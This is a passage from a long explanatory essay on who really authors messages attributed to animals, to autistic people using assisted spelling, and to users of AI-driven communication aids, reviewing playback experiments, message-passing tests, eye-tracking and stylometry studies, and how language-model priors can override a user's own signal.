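where *b* is the average number of bits of information about the best translator that each experiment provides. If *b* is 1, *c* is 4, ε is 1/2400 and *n* is large, the gap is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because the result holds for any loss between 0 and 1, it shows that recordings are enough to find a translator with a low loss, but not that a low loss means a correct translation. A loss based on shuffling gives the learning procedure no basis for choosing the accurate whale translator over the embellished one. Paradise and colleagues suggest adding observations such as location or feeding to the loss, which would help more with "food" than with "lonely". They also accept that experiments may be particularly useful for fine distinctions and for counterfactuals (what the animal would have done in other circumstances). Separating "hide" from "I'm frightened"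 probably requires both a fine distinction and counterfactuals.

### Choosing the observation that separates two meanings

*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) presents a protocol for the everyday version of Quine's problem. The title refers to a story, probably untrue, that Captain Cook's expedition asked local people for the name of an animal and wrote down the reply without being able to check how the speaker had understood the question. Cordella and Cappelli call an unnoticed false translation a "kangaroo".

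The researchers built a world of 32 scenes, each with one to four shapes that are triangles or circles, red or blue, and fast or still. An "alien" speaker, usually a simple program but sometimes GPT-4o-mini, describes the scenes using six invented words. For example, "zumu" means red and fast, and "tin" means an odd number of shapes. No word distinguishes triangles from circles. A second program has to learn the words, and the researchers can check its answers because they wrote the dictionary.

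The learning program begins with 32 possible meanings for each word, covering single properties and pairs of properties. After each scene, it deletes the meanings that don't fit what the speaker said. Suppose "red and fast" and "red and triangle" are the only two left for "zumu". Showing another fast red triangle would be useless, because both meanings predict the word. A still red triangle would separate them. If *N* meanings are left and *V* of them predict the word for a given scene, the program looks first for the scene with the highest value of

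min(*V*, *N* − *V*)

This is zero when all the meanings agree and highest when they split evenly.

The program records its prediction before it shows the scene, so it can't adjust the prediction to fit the answer. It accepts a translation only after a full round of correct predictions and at least one pair of scenes that differ in a single property and in whether the speaker used the word. It tests words that fail in a second, stricter round, and it withdraws an accepted translation if a later prediction is wrong.

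When the program tested its predictions on random scenes, 12 of 50 runs ended with a false translation. None of the 50 runs did when it chose the scenes itself and used the second round, and it learned an average of 4.72 of the six words, up from 4.18. Those 50 runs covered 300 words, so the true error rate per word could still be as high as 1%.

Cordella and Cappelli then limited what the program could observe to 24 scenes in which "red and fast" and "red and triangle" always make the same prediction. A program that only observed these scenes chose the wrong meaning in all 50 runs, although it had eliminated meanings correctly. When the full protocol could also construct scenes outside the 24, it ruled out the false meaning every time but left the word untranslated in 22 runs. When the researchers removed the other eight scenes, the full protocol accepted both meanings in 9 of the 50 runs,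 a result they call "underdetermined", and gave no translation in the other 41.

When the evidence fits several translations, an animal translator could report them all, for example as "either 'hide' or 'I'm frightened'". Most pet apps show a single label or sentence, so users don't see the alternatives.

The speaker in these tests always used the words correctly. In a further experiment, Cordella and Cappelli added noise by giving each word a fixed chance of being wrongly included or left out.

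| Chance of error per word | Words learned correctly per run, out of six | False translations in 50 runs | Share of accepted translations that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.72 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 3.54 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 2.38 | 4 | 3% |
| 10% | 1.16 | 5 | 8% |

A user sees only the translations the program accepts, and at 10% noise about one in twelve of those is false. Cordella and Cappelli stress that false translations remain rare overall and that noise mostly makes the program give no answer.

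They also tried two words whose meanings the program could not express, one of which meant "more objects than in the previous scene". The program left both words untranslated in all 30 runs. When the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested possible meanings for the program to test, the program translated 72% of the words correctly and none falsely. A language model could similarly suggest meanings for an animal's call, as long as something other than the model tests them.

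### What 32 scenes leave out

Researchers can show the alien speaker any scene and it answers every time, whereas a whale calls when it chooses to and may respond differently to the same event on different days. The 10% noise level may well be too low for field recordings, in which researchers often can't tell which animal called or what it had noticed.

The alien's words also refer only to things that an observer can see. None of them means "lonely", so the absence of false translations doesn't show how well the protocol would handle claims about feelings. To distinguish "lonely" from "separated from the group", a researcher would need animals that were alone but not lonely, and a way to know that they weren't lonely. This is harder to arrange than showing a still red triangle.

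Cordella and Cappelli say they tested only one form of Quine's problem, in which the rival meanings fit different scenes. This excludes pairs such as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", which fit the same scenes. They say they also did not test synonyms, meanings that come in degrees or deceptive speakers. But their method is to work out what each rival meaning predicts and then choose a case where the predictions differ. This doesn't depend on the world being small, so field researchers can do it by playing sounds through a loudspeaker.

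### Playing rumbles back to elephants

An elephant's rumble might be addressed to one particular listener or to anyone in the family. Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) tested this on wild elephants in Kenya in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*. They selected 469 rumbles for which they were confident of the intended listener, for example because only one adult was away from the group or only one elephant replied.

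A random forest classifier picked the right listener for 27.5% of 437 elephant rumbles. To measure how well it could do without information from the sound, the researchers scrambled the acoustic measurements and retrained it 10,000 times, which gave an average of 8.0%. This is a fairer baseline than guessing evenly among the 117 listeners, which would be right less than 1% of the time, because some elephants received many more of the recorded calls than others.

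The classifier could have beaten 8.0% by recognising the caller's voice, since each caller typically had only a few listeners in the data. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared rumbles from the same caller. Rumbles to the same listener were more alike than rumbles to different listeners, even after controlling for the type of relationship, the behavioural context and whether the recordings came from the same day. But when the classifier had to identify a listener from callers it had not heard addressing that elephant, it was right only 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the scrambled versions. If different elephants use the same "name" for one individual, the classifier couldn't detect it. In a separate analysis, calls from different callers to the same listener were slightly more alike than chance would predict.

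Recording conditions may have inflated the 27.5%. Pardo and colleagues found that rumbles from the same day resembled each other, but they don't mention keeping each day's recordings together when they divided the data for the classifier. *Female African elephant rumbles differ between populations and sympatric social groups* describes a stricter method for identifying callers, with whole days of each caller's recordings set aside for testing.

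The playback experiment doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers hid a loudspeaker about 50 metres from an elephant and played a rumble that a known caller had originally directed at her. At least a week earlier or later, they played her a rumble that the same caller had directed at a different elephant. Because the same caller made both rumbles, a preference for a particular relative couldn't explain a difference in her response. Fourteen of the 17 elephants heard one rumble of each kind, and most of the others heard only one kind.

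The researchers did not know which kind of rumble they were playing until they had scored all the video and audio. This blinding kept an observer who expected a reaction from counting a doubtful step as an approach. It also kept the people in the vehicle from unintentionally acting differently in the two conditions, as Clever Hans's questioners had. Tests of assisted spelling take a related precaution by giving the speller information that the helper doesn't have.

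An elephant that had not yet approached was nearly nine times as likely to start approaching at any given moment when the rumble had originally been addressed to her. Elephants also replied sooner to these rumbles and made about 2.4 times as many calls. Two measures of vigilance showed no clear difference. Pardo and colleagues did not correct for testing five measures. Dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by five gives 1%. The differences in speed of approach and speed of reply still meet that threshold, and the difference in number of calls is borderline.

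### Are they names?

Kurt Hammerschmidt of the German Primate Center rejected the study's conclusion in Science Media Centre Spain's *African elephants address each other with name-like calls, study finds* (2024). He said that a good classifier in this kind of research should be at least four to ten times better than chance, while the study's 27.5% is only about 3.4 times the chance level of 8.0%. He mentioned a study of coo calls that reached about 50 times chance, but it appears to have identified the callers, which is easier because every caller has a different voice. A classifier that falls short of his threshold can also be detecting a real but weak signal.

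His criticism of the playback is more serious. He counted only three of the 17 elephants as calling more in response to rumbles meant for them, so the finding on number of calls may depend on very few animals. Pardo and colleagues reply in part that only one elephant clearly reacted more strongly to the other rumble. Both can be true if many elephants barely reacted to either. Repeating the playback with more elephants would do more to resolve the disagreement than further argument over the statistics.

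Hammerschmidt also thinks the callers may be imitating the listener, as dolphins do. Against this, the classifier got 32.6% right, compared with a baseline of 17.9%, even on rumbles that were less like the listener's voice than usual for that caller. But another test for imitation only narrowly missed statistical significance, and Pardo and colleagues say only that elephants "probably" don't rely on imitation.

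Robert Barton of Durham University accepts that the similarities are interesting but calls talk of names "fanciful". An elephant could learn to associate a sound with an individual without using it as a symbol for that individual. Karl Berg, a biologist at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley who was not involved in the study, told WFDD that the playback results looked "very convincing", but wondered whether the sounds were names or nicknames.

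Another explanation is that each caller calls to each companion in a particular manner, perhaps more warmly to one sister than to another. A listener could then recognise how her sister usually calls to her, even if the rumble contains no label. Pardo and colleagues controlled for types of relationship, such as mother and calf, but two relationships of the same type can still differ. This explanation would also fit the classifier's failure across callers.

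Following Cordella and Cappelli's approach, researchers would look for a test where the two explanations predict different results. If they could isolate the supposed name, they could put it into the voice of an elephant who has a different relationship with the listener. They could also play a call containing one elephant's supposed name to a third elephant and watch whether she looks towards the one named. Pardo and colleagues say they can't yet isolate the labels, but that doing so would let researchers test whether elephants understand a label used by a third party.

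Live Science's *Do other animals call each other by name?* reports three criteria for a name that Kelly Jaakkola of the Dolphin Research Center in Florida and her colleagues proposed in July 2026. A name must refer to one individual, stand for that individual in the user's mind, and have the same meaning for at least two individuals. Jaakkola thinks bottlenose dolphins come closest to meeting these criteria and that there needs to be more evidence that elephants meet the second. The elephant results on shared meaning are also mixed. *Name use by companion parrots* says no one has yet found unequivocal name use in wild animals.

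Researchers disagree for similar reasons about whether marmosets use names. Jaakkola suggested that the apparent names might be imitation. The marmoset team replied in *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates* (2025) that the calls are socially learned and don't derive from the listener's own calls.

The elephant evidence supports "this rumble is for her" reasonably well, but it doesn't yet justify the title of Colorado State University's press release, *Elephants have names for each other like people do, new study shows*. A translation such as "Come here, I miss you" would be even less justified, since the playback did not test whether the caller missed anyone.

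### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

Yovel and Rechavi's *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* lists three obstacles to communicating with animals. People can't easily tell what context an AI-generated call belongs to, and researchers have to check any context that AI finds in recordings against the animals' responses. Animals also communicate about only a limited range of things, such as danger and courtship, so they may have no call that expresses what a person wants to say.

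*Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* (Advanced Science News, 2023) describes the aim as getting an animal to respond as it would to a member of its own species. A robotic honeybee has partly achieved this by imitating the waggle dance, which bees use to direct one another to food, and live bees followed its directions to the food. This is unusually strong evidence of meaning because researchers can compare where the bees fly with where the dance directed them. Yovel suggests that the robot might have recruited more bees if it had also reproduced the electric fields that bees may sense.

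Responses to alarm calls are less specific. Soltis, King and colleagues (2014), in *African Elephant Alarm Calls Distinguish between Threats from Humans and Bees*, recorded the calls that elephants made on hearing the voices of Samburu men, who compete with them for water. Other elephants became vigilant and fled when they heard the recordings. That response is consistent with translating the call as "danger", "people", "run" or "I'm frightened". Comparing these calls with those made in response to bees can help identify the threat, but it cannot show whether the caller was reporting a threat or expressing fear.

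A system could therefore pass the Doctor Dolittle challenge without being able to translate. If elephants fled from a generated call as they do from a real alarm call, the researchers would know that the call was convincing, but they wouldn't know which English sentence translates it.

### What playback costs the animals

Paradise and colleagues developed ShufflEval partly to avoid playback, and they list studies in which playback did harm. Male sperm whales abandoned feeding and resting dives when they heard recordings of killer whales. Toadfish called less and had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol after hearing recordings of dolphins. Song sparrows exposed to recorded predator sounds over a long period produced 40% fewer young.

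These cases are a poor guide to the effect of playing one family call to an elephant, because they involve predators and the sparrows heard the sounds repeatedly. Pardo told Colorado State University that his elephants "were probably temporarily confused" and then went on with their lives, though this was his impression and not a measurement. Friendly calls can have lasting effects too. Paradise and colleagues cite marmosets that became more affectionate as a group while researchers played them affectionate calls every day. This may not have harmed the marmosets, but the playback created some of the behaviour that a researcher might have taken as evidence of what the calls meant.

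Researchers can reduce the harm to animals by discarding incoherent translators before playing any calls, and then playing only calls that would distinguish between two specific meanings. Testing some claims about feelings, though, involves causing harm. To find out whether a call expresses fear or is only a signal to hide, researchers may have to frighten an animal and measure its fear by something other than the call.

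## Assisted spelling: messages supplied by the helper

In assisted spelling, a helper supports the arm of a person who can't speak, or holds up a board of letters, while the person points to one letter after another. Many of the spellers are autistic. Some of the messages are eloquent, and people disagree about who composes them. Assisted spelling is much easier to test than animal translation, because a researcher can show the speller a picture of a ball and know that the answer should be "ball", while nobody knows how an elephant's rumble should read in English.

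### Who holds what

In facilitated communication (FC), the helper, or facilitator, supports the speller's hand, wrist, elbow or sleeve over a keyboard or letter board. In the Rapid Prompting Method (RPM), the helper usually holds the board in the air and continually prompts the speller. Soma Mukhopadhyay created RPM while teaching her autistic son Tito. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained under her, started a similar method called Spelling to Communicate (S2C). S2C has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries, according to *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (Oman Observer, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

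The same report describes a session with Ally Betchan, a 22-year-old Texan who doesn't speak. She pointed to letters to spell "Donna knows" and then seemed to get stuck. Mukhopadhyay occasionally tapped her on the thigh or leaned toward a letter, and Ally eventually spelled "caring hurts". Mukhopadhyay called the result a life lesson.

*Whose Voice Is It?* (Elleseff, 2026), a guide critical of these methods, lists touch, gaze, facial expression, pacing, the position of the board and subtle correction as ways a helper can influence a spelled message. The helper may also have to decide which letter a hasty jab was aimed at and when the sentence is over. Mukhopadhyay agrees that people can influence the output in many ways and says she often sees parents do it, but she doesn't think this discredits the method.

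The most sceptical critics of assisted spelling argue both that helpers cue the right letters and that spellers don't point where the helpers say they do. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism calls this a contradiction, but both claims could be true if a helper steers the speller to some letters and misreads others.

### Steering without knowing it

Most critics attribute the messages to the ideomotor effect rather than to lying by the helper. In this effect, people's expectations or thoughts lead them to make small movements that they neither intend nor notice. A facilitator who expects the word "ball" might relax her grip slightly as the speller's finger nears the B. If the speller learns to press where the grip relaxes, the pair will type "ball", and the facilitator will feel that she only followed. The people who questioned the horse Clever Hans unintentionally cued him in a similar way.

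A helper's sincerity is therefore not evidence of who wrote the message. The helper's impression of following the speller's movements isn't evidence either, because the ideomotor effect would produce the same impression.

### Showing the helper a different picture

In a message-passing test, the speller receives information that the facilitator doesn't have and then tries to type it. In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues published a classic example from a centre for autistic people in Schenectady, New York. According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, the staff had taken up FC enthusiastically and expected the test to provide some evidence that it worked. The 12 spellers were the centre's most competent users of FC, and nine reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations.

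The researchers used a screen so that they could show the speller and the facilitator different pictures of everyday objects. In some trials only the speller saw a picture. In others both saw one, either the same or different. Staff unfamiliar with FC judged the answers from 180 trials and found no clearly correct answer when only the speller had seen a picture. When the pictures differed, the only correct answers named the facilitator's picture, according to the study's abstract, which SUNY Cortland reproduces.

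Suppose the speller sees a key, the facilitator sees a cup, and the pair types "cup". Anxiety, poor motor control or trouble finding words could explain why the speller didn't type "key", but not why the pair typed the name of the object that only the facilitator saw.

Defenders object that such tests are unnatural and stressful. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tried to meet this objection. They tested all 11 children who used FC in two Finnish schools, so that they could not be accused of picking unsuitable cases. A speech therapist the children knew ran the sessions with their usual paper keyboards. The facilitators closed their eyes while the therapist showed an item, instead of sitting behind a screen. The researchers accepted misspellings and near misses, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife.

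The pairs got 81 of 100 items right when the facilitators knew the answer, but 3 of 190 right or partly right when they didn't. Item difficulty can't explain the gap, because the pairs correctly named familiar objects such as a ball and a watch 83% of the time when the facilitator could see them and 2% of the time when she couldn't.

In another task, the therapist showed each child a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage and privately gave the facilitator the word "sleeps". One pair typed "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". Four answers mentioned a girl, and none mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The facilitators seem to have built a plausible scene around a single word, as a language model does when a signal carries little information.

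Saloviita and colleagues also tested the idea that a movement problem stops these children from typing alone. Eight of ten children pointed without help to all ten pictures they were asked for, but only two could point to named letters and numbers. One of those two wrote by herself that the teddy bear in a picture was eating honey, but with a facilitator she produced nonsense about the same picture.

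Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, the psychologists who ran the best-known study in favour of letter boards, offer lack of practice as another possible explanation for failed tests. They point out that children who talk spend years telling adults things the adults don't know, while non-speaking children get no such practice, and letter-board lessons use material the helper already knows. This could explain some failures, and researchers could let spellers practise before testing them. But if spellers can't yet report what their helper doesn't know, a message about something the helper never witnessed deserves particular doubt.

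### An accusation of abuse

In 1992, messages typed with a facilitator appeared to show Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic girl, accusing her father and brother of sexual abuse. Lawyers in the case asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, to find out whether the words were hers. He showed Wheaton and the facilitator pictures that did not always match. According to the Oman Observer, every object the pair named correctly was one the facilitator had been shown.

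The result showed that the messages were not good evidence that Wheaton had been abused, but it could not rule out abuse. A false accusation harms the people accused. It also harms the speller, because others give less weight to her own signs of distress or affection once they believe they have her testimony. But ignoring such a message could leave someone in danger. Elleseff recommends following the usual safeguarding rules while looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the facilitator.

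### Much less evidence on held boards

Saloviita and colleagues found that since 1999 every controlled message-passing study of touch-based facilitated communication (FC) had counted against it, while every study without such controls had reported support for it. Defenders note some partial successes in message-passing tests, but the overall proportion of correct messages is tiny.

Reviewers have found almost no usable research on RPM and S2C. *Rapid Prompting Method and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Schlosser and Hemsley, 2019) found no study of RPM that met its criteria. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, a repeat of that search found 5,856 published studies that mention RPM or its variants, but none adequately tested authorship. The resulting review, *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser,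 Howard and colleagues, 2026), calls for controlled trials and says that people should stop using the methods until such trials have shown them to be valid.

A review that finds no eligible studies doesn't show that a method fails. Vikram Jaswal of the University of Virginia told The Transmitter that the review's criteria were too narrow because they excluded eye-tracking and analyses of movement and style. But the evidence is missing partly because leading practitioners, including Mukhopadhyay, refuse to take part in blinded tests, which they say put undue stress on disabled people. One message-passing study was due to appear in 2018, but the mother who had acted as facilitator for her son withdrew her consent over privacy. Its abstract, which is still online, reports no evidence of authentic communication in the single pair it describes.

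The case against touch-based FC therefore rests on direct tests, while the case against held boards rests mostly on their similarity to FC. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) stated in 2018 that FC is discredited and should not be used, and that it doesn't recommend RPM. It warns against treating messages from either as the disabled person's own. The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication (ISAAC) had already declined to support FC in 2014. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the aids and methods used by people who can't rely on speech. Many of these, such as speech-generating devices, don't require a helper to choose the words.

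The National Autism Center (2026) described S2C and RPM as "long-discredited" approaches under new names. That description is fair for FC but overstates the evidence against boards held by a helper. Advocates of spelling have meanwhile gained influence in Washington. A federal autism panel that includes spellers and their parents passed a resolution in 2026 calling "robust" communication programmes essential, as KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* reports.

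### The case for the spellers

In *Why Wouldn't You Try It?*, published by the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, Strauss (2026) responds to warnings about believing in spelling by arguing that refusing to believe in it is dangerous. If a person is composing the messages, a school that takes the board away leaves them without language. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who is running her own blinded tests, similarly wants researchers to weigh the danger that helpers influence the messages against the danger of underestimating people who do understand.

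The most detailed evidence for assisted spelling comes from *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). Nine experienced letter-board users wore glasses that recorded where they looked. An assistant read an article aloud, asked 24 questions about it, and held the board without touching them. One participant, asked about something he had to wait for, spelled an answer that included "I feel like world is waiting on me".

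The spellers took a median of about 0.95 seconds between letters in correctly spelled words, and 94% of the letters they chose fitted the word they were spelling. They looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second ahead. Like practised typists, they paused longer before a new word and were quicker with common letter pairs, such as "nt", than with rare ones, such as "tn".

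Jaswal and colleagues argue that cues couldn't produce this pattern. For each choice, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 letters, and the speller would have to notice, interpret and act on the signal, all within about a second. The argument does count against one version of the sceptical case, in which the assistant moves the board to meet a passive finger.

Jaswal and colleagues recorded where the spellers looked and pointed, but this is weaker evidence against subtle cueing than against a signal for every letter. A speller who knows some English spelling doesn't need a signal for each letter, since "sunfl" leaves little choice about the rest. The pauses between words could come from the assistant, who also knows where words begin and may take a moment to think of the next one. The assistant also knew the article and the questions, so the design can't separate what she knew from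 what the spellers knew.

A small change to the study could have shown whether the assistant was supplying the answers. Each lesson included seven comprehension questions with only one possible answer, such as one about the corpse flower's natural environment. Somebody else could have read out the article and the questions while the assistant was out of the room. If the speller had then answered correctly at one letter a second, it would have been very hard to attribute the answers to the assistant.

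In a later study, Jaswal's team had 31 autistic teenagers and adults tap letters as they flashed on a tablet. About half were faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had heard earlier, according to The Transmitter's *Some minimally verbal autistic people show signs of written language familiarity*. Because the tablet indicated each letter, this is better evidence of some participants' familiarity with written English than the eye-tracking was. But recognising a familiar sequence is much easier than composing a sentence, and several outside researchers worried that people would use the result to promote assisted spelling.

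### A style of one's own

Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, looked for evidence of the speller's contribution in the writing itself. They collected texts typed with touch-based FC at two Italian centres, from 17 people who couldn't write independently. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, counts how often particular words or strings of letters appear in each text. Software then measures how much these frequencies differ between texts and groups the most similar texts.

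Texts typed with one facilitator could be grouped by speller, which Nicoli and colleagues reasoned should not happen if facilitators were the only authors. Spellers' styles also remained detectable when they worked with several facilitators. The researchers conclude that the texts are co-authored, and suggest that touch could be a useful teaching aid even for people who will never type alone.

Timo Saloviita, who led the Finnish study, has argued that facilitators may change their style while facilitating. Just as a novelist gives each character a different voice, a facilitator who has worked with someone for years may develop a distinct voice for that person without noticing. This explanation fits the second experiment less easily, because several facilitators would have to arrive at a similar voice for one person. That could happen if they had read the person's earlier texts or talked to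 one another about them.

Nicoli and colleagues warn that stylometry can't show whose thoughts a text expresses. A speller could add favourite words or habits of movement to a message whose content came from the facilitator. In an accusation of abuse or a medical decision, the content matters most.

### A specialist changes his mind

Barry Prizant, a speech-language pathologist, sat on a panel about facilitated communication (FC) at an autism conference in July 1991, soon after Douglas Biklen brought the method from Australia to the United States. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, Prizant (2026) recalls excited testimonials that FC worked for everybody, and two parents who warned him that questioning it in public would ruin his reputation. He asked at the time what "it works" meant, and whether the successes, if real, might point to a subtype of autism. He now accepts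 that assisted communication can be authentic.

In 2026 Prizant joined Jaswal and others in a commentary on why researchers need to study assisted methods of teaching typing (listed by the University of Toronto, 2026). They wrote that they did not mean more message-passing studies. An experienced clinician's change of view is a good reason to investigate, but clinicians form their impressions in the same sessions where the authorship of the messages is disputed. Only a test that separates real successes from apparent ones can answer Prizant's question about a subtype.

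People who go on to type alone provide much stronger evidence. Tito Mukhopadhyay moved from the letter board to writing and typing by himself, and had published an autobiography by age 11. His mother told the New York Times that about 15 of the thousands of non-speakers she has trained have gone on to write or type on their own.

Critics set a demanding standard for independence. *Virtual facilitation* objects that a helper sits close by, watches the keyboard, prompts and shifts her body in two videos offered as proof of independent typing. *Can Jaswal's "LetterBoxes" substitute for letterboards?* asserts that none of the few minimally speaking autistic people who type entirely alone began with an assisted method. Tito is a counterexample if the newspaper's account of him is right.

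Someone who types with nobody nearby to cue them has shown that they can write. This doesn't establish that they composed every earlier message, and it is weak evidence about spellers who still need a helper. But it does show that a person who has never spoken can have written language.

### A test large enough to find the exceptions

David Amaral of the University of California, Davis, who edits the journal that published the commentary, thinks both camps have become too dogmatic. He told The Transmitter that some autistic people may benefit from facilitated communication, especially those who later spell independently. He would like researchers to use various methods to identify them. He also called message passing "a very reasonable strategy", provided the sample is large enough to show that the method works for some people and not for others.

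If genuine spellers are rare, a small study can easily miss them. If one in a hundred could pass, a study of 12 people chosen at random would have an 11% chance of including at least one, while a study of 300 would have a 95% chance. The Schenectady team improved the odds by choosing its 12 best spellers, but even if all 12 failed, that wouldn't rule out exceptions elsewhere.

A fair study would also need many trials per person, so that one lucky answer didn't count as success. Elleseff recommends an independent evaluator, cameras at several angles, rules for success fixed in advance, and comparison trials in which the helper does know the answer. If a speller also failed the comparison trials, the problem might be tiredness or distress that day. Bringing in an unfamiliar helper isn't enough, because a helper who knows the answer can still cue it.

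Hemsley, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding the communication rights of minimally- or non-speaking people*, treat testing who writes the messages as a way to protect the speller's right to communicate for themselves. Defenders of assisted spelling often describe such testing as an insult. Refusing to test harms spellers who really are writing the messages, because they then have no way to prove it to a sceptical school or court.

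### Machines in the helper's place

The same test applies when the helper is an AI system. Neither users' sincere belief in a device nor the fluency of its sentences shows that the words came from the person wearing it. A tester has to give the person information that the system can't get from the conversation, the camera or the person's past messages, and see whether that information appears in the output. The tester can also disconnect the person's signal, or substitute someone else's, and check whether the system keeps producing similar messages.

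Engineers are already building machines to do some of the helper's work. Jaswal and Diwakar Krishnamurthy of the University of Calgary have worked on a headset that shows a virtual letter board. To train it, an experienced helper imitated three common patterns of movement while sensors tracked the user's head, palm and fingertip and the physical board. A machine-learning model then learned where to place the virtual board as the user moves. *Virtual facilitation*, which is otherwise critical of the project, points out that the model seems to have no information about what the user is supposed to spell. It concedes that if people produced their usual messages with the headset and no human helper, that would come close to passing a message-passing test.

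A second headset system, LetterBox, replaces the board with virtual cubes that the user grabs and puts in order. The human helper sees the letters in a different order from the user, so pointing or leaning towards a cube would do little to cue the right letter. In a 2025 study of 19 letter-board and keyboard users, spelling accuracy averaged 90.91%, and 14 people answered at least four of five personal questions, such as what their favourite colour was.

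*Can Jaswal's "LetterBoxes" substitute for letterboards?* replies that the training task was to unscramble common words the researcher had just said aloud, and that nobody can check whether "blue" is a person's favourite colour. Someone could have learned to spell "blue" whenever they heard the word "colour". The results are reasonable evidence that many participants can spell without being shown where each letter is, which is more than some critics would have predicted. To find out whether they can also tell people things, the researchers could show each participant a short film that nobody else in the room has seen and ask what happened in it.

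The Gauntlet (2025), the University of Calgary's student newspaper, describes another idea from Krishnamurthy's team, an AI agent that prompts the speller to focus. The agent couldn't supply a message if it only said "keep going" at fixed intervals, but if it predicted the next word and timed its prompts to match, it could cue the speller just as a human helper can.

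## Communication aids and brain implants: messages completed by a language model

Many communication aids already predict the user's next word, because spelling out a message is slow. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He typed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, so a ten-word sentence took him over a minute and a half. A language model can speed this up by guessing most of a sentence from a few letters, symbols or glances, or from brain signals. But the more the model guesses, the weaker the sentence is as evidence of what the person meant.

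### From a few letters to a sentence

One method is abbreviation expansion. The user types only the first letter of each word, such as "c y o t w", and the model proposes sentences that fit, such as "Can you open the window?" and "Could you order the wine?" The user picks one, often by looking at it, and the device speaks it aloud. If none is right, the user types more letters. The letters limit the model's proposals a good deal, since every word has to start with the letter the user typed.

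Symbols usually limit the model less. Suppose someone asks a woman in a care home about her weekend, and she selects the symbols for "sister" and "visit". The model could offer her these sentences.

| Candidate | What the model added |
|---|---|
| "My sister visited." | That the visit happened |
| "I want my sister to visit." | A wish |
| "My sister visited and it was lovely!" | That the visit happened, and that she enjoyed it |
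| "I'm upset that my sister didn't visit." | That the visit did not happen, and distress |

All four candidates fit the two symbols, so her choice matters a great deal. If the sister came and they quarrelled, none of them is right. She may still accept "lovely", because correcting it would take many more selections and her listener is waiting. A care worker might then write in her notes that she enjoyed the visit.

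Choosing a suggestion is weaker evidence of intent than composing the same message. Picking one of four sentences gives at most two bits of information, as much as answering two yes-or-no questions. Spelling out "lovely" takes six choices from 26 letters, and someone who makes all six correctly almost certainly had the word in mind. A person can also select a sentence by accident, pick the first one out of habit, or be unable to read the others. Designers can reduce these problems by offering "none of these" and by always including a suggestion that adds as little as possible to what the person entered.

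### "Tired" when the person may mean "scared"

The rule for combining a signal with a language-model prior, which the discussion of animal translation introduced, also applies to communication aids. Suppose a woman spells by gaze on an alphabetical board, typing only initials. She looks at "I", and then her gaze wavers between "S" and "T", which are next to each other. The device is deciding between "I'm scared" and "I'm tired". Her gaze favours "scared" by 3 to 1, but the language model considers "tired" ten times as likely before taking her gaze into account. The odds are then

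tired : scared = (10 × 1) : (1 × 3) = 10 : 3

The probability of "tired" is 10/13, so the device outputs "I'm tired" with 77% confidence. Without her gaze at the second letter, the probability would have been 10/11, or 91%. Her signal was therefore evidence against the message the device attributed to her. If she tried again and her gaze gave equally strong, independent evidence, "tired" would still lead with 53%. "Scared" would take the lead only after a third such attempt, with 73%.

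The 77% could be accurate. Suppose she means "tired" ten times as often as "scared", and her gaze leans towards the right letter three times in four. Out of 110 messages, 100 would mean "tired" and 10 "scared". The device would output "I'm tired" all 110 times, because a single look towards "S" can't outweigh the prior. It would be right 91% of the time but get all 10 "scared" messages wrong.

The confidence figure will also be wrong if the prior doesn't fit her situation. A model learns how often people in general write "I'm tired". For someone who has just woken on a ventilator at three in the morning, the two messages might be equally likely, and the same gaze would make "scared" 75% likely. Showing both sentences and letting her choose would require one extra selection, which is worthwhile when the two messages would lead a carer to do different things.

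### Speed and authorship

People who use these aids have good reasons to want help from AI. Lorah, MacNeil and colleagues, in *Spurring innovation in AAC technology through collaborative dreaming and needs finding*, interviewed 13 adults with developmental disabilities who use AAC. A research team member who also uses AAC led most of the interviews. The participants found their devices cumbersome and poorly connected to each other and to their surroundings. They were hopeful about future technology but raised ethical concerns. Lorah and colleagues cite earlier studies in which aids that also picked up the other speaker's speech made communication more efficient, both for people with severe motor impairments and for young autistic children. That efficiency benefits users, but it doesn't show whether they would have composed those sentences themselves.

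*AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) explains that users often limit themselves to one or two words because the conversation moves on before they can finish. Stored phrases work well for ordering a coffee, but users also want to tell stories, joke and sound like themselves. A language model can help them finish an anecdote before the subject changes, which they can't do when spelling slowly.

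The same paper compares some uses of language models with facilitated communication. Griffiths and colleagues simulated an aid that listens to the other person and replies by itself. They typed remarks about rain and a planned pub crawl into ChatGPT, which answered that rain "can be cozy" and that the pub crawl sounded like great fun. A listener might have enjoyed the chat, although the supposed user had contributed nothing to it. In a second simulation, they gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who liked Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produced friendly remarks about both. If a parent or carer had written that profile, the opinions in it might be out of date or never have been hers.

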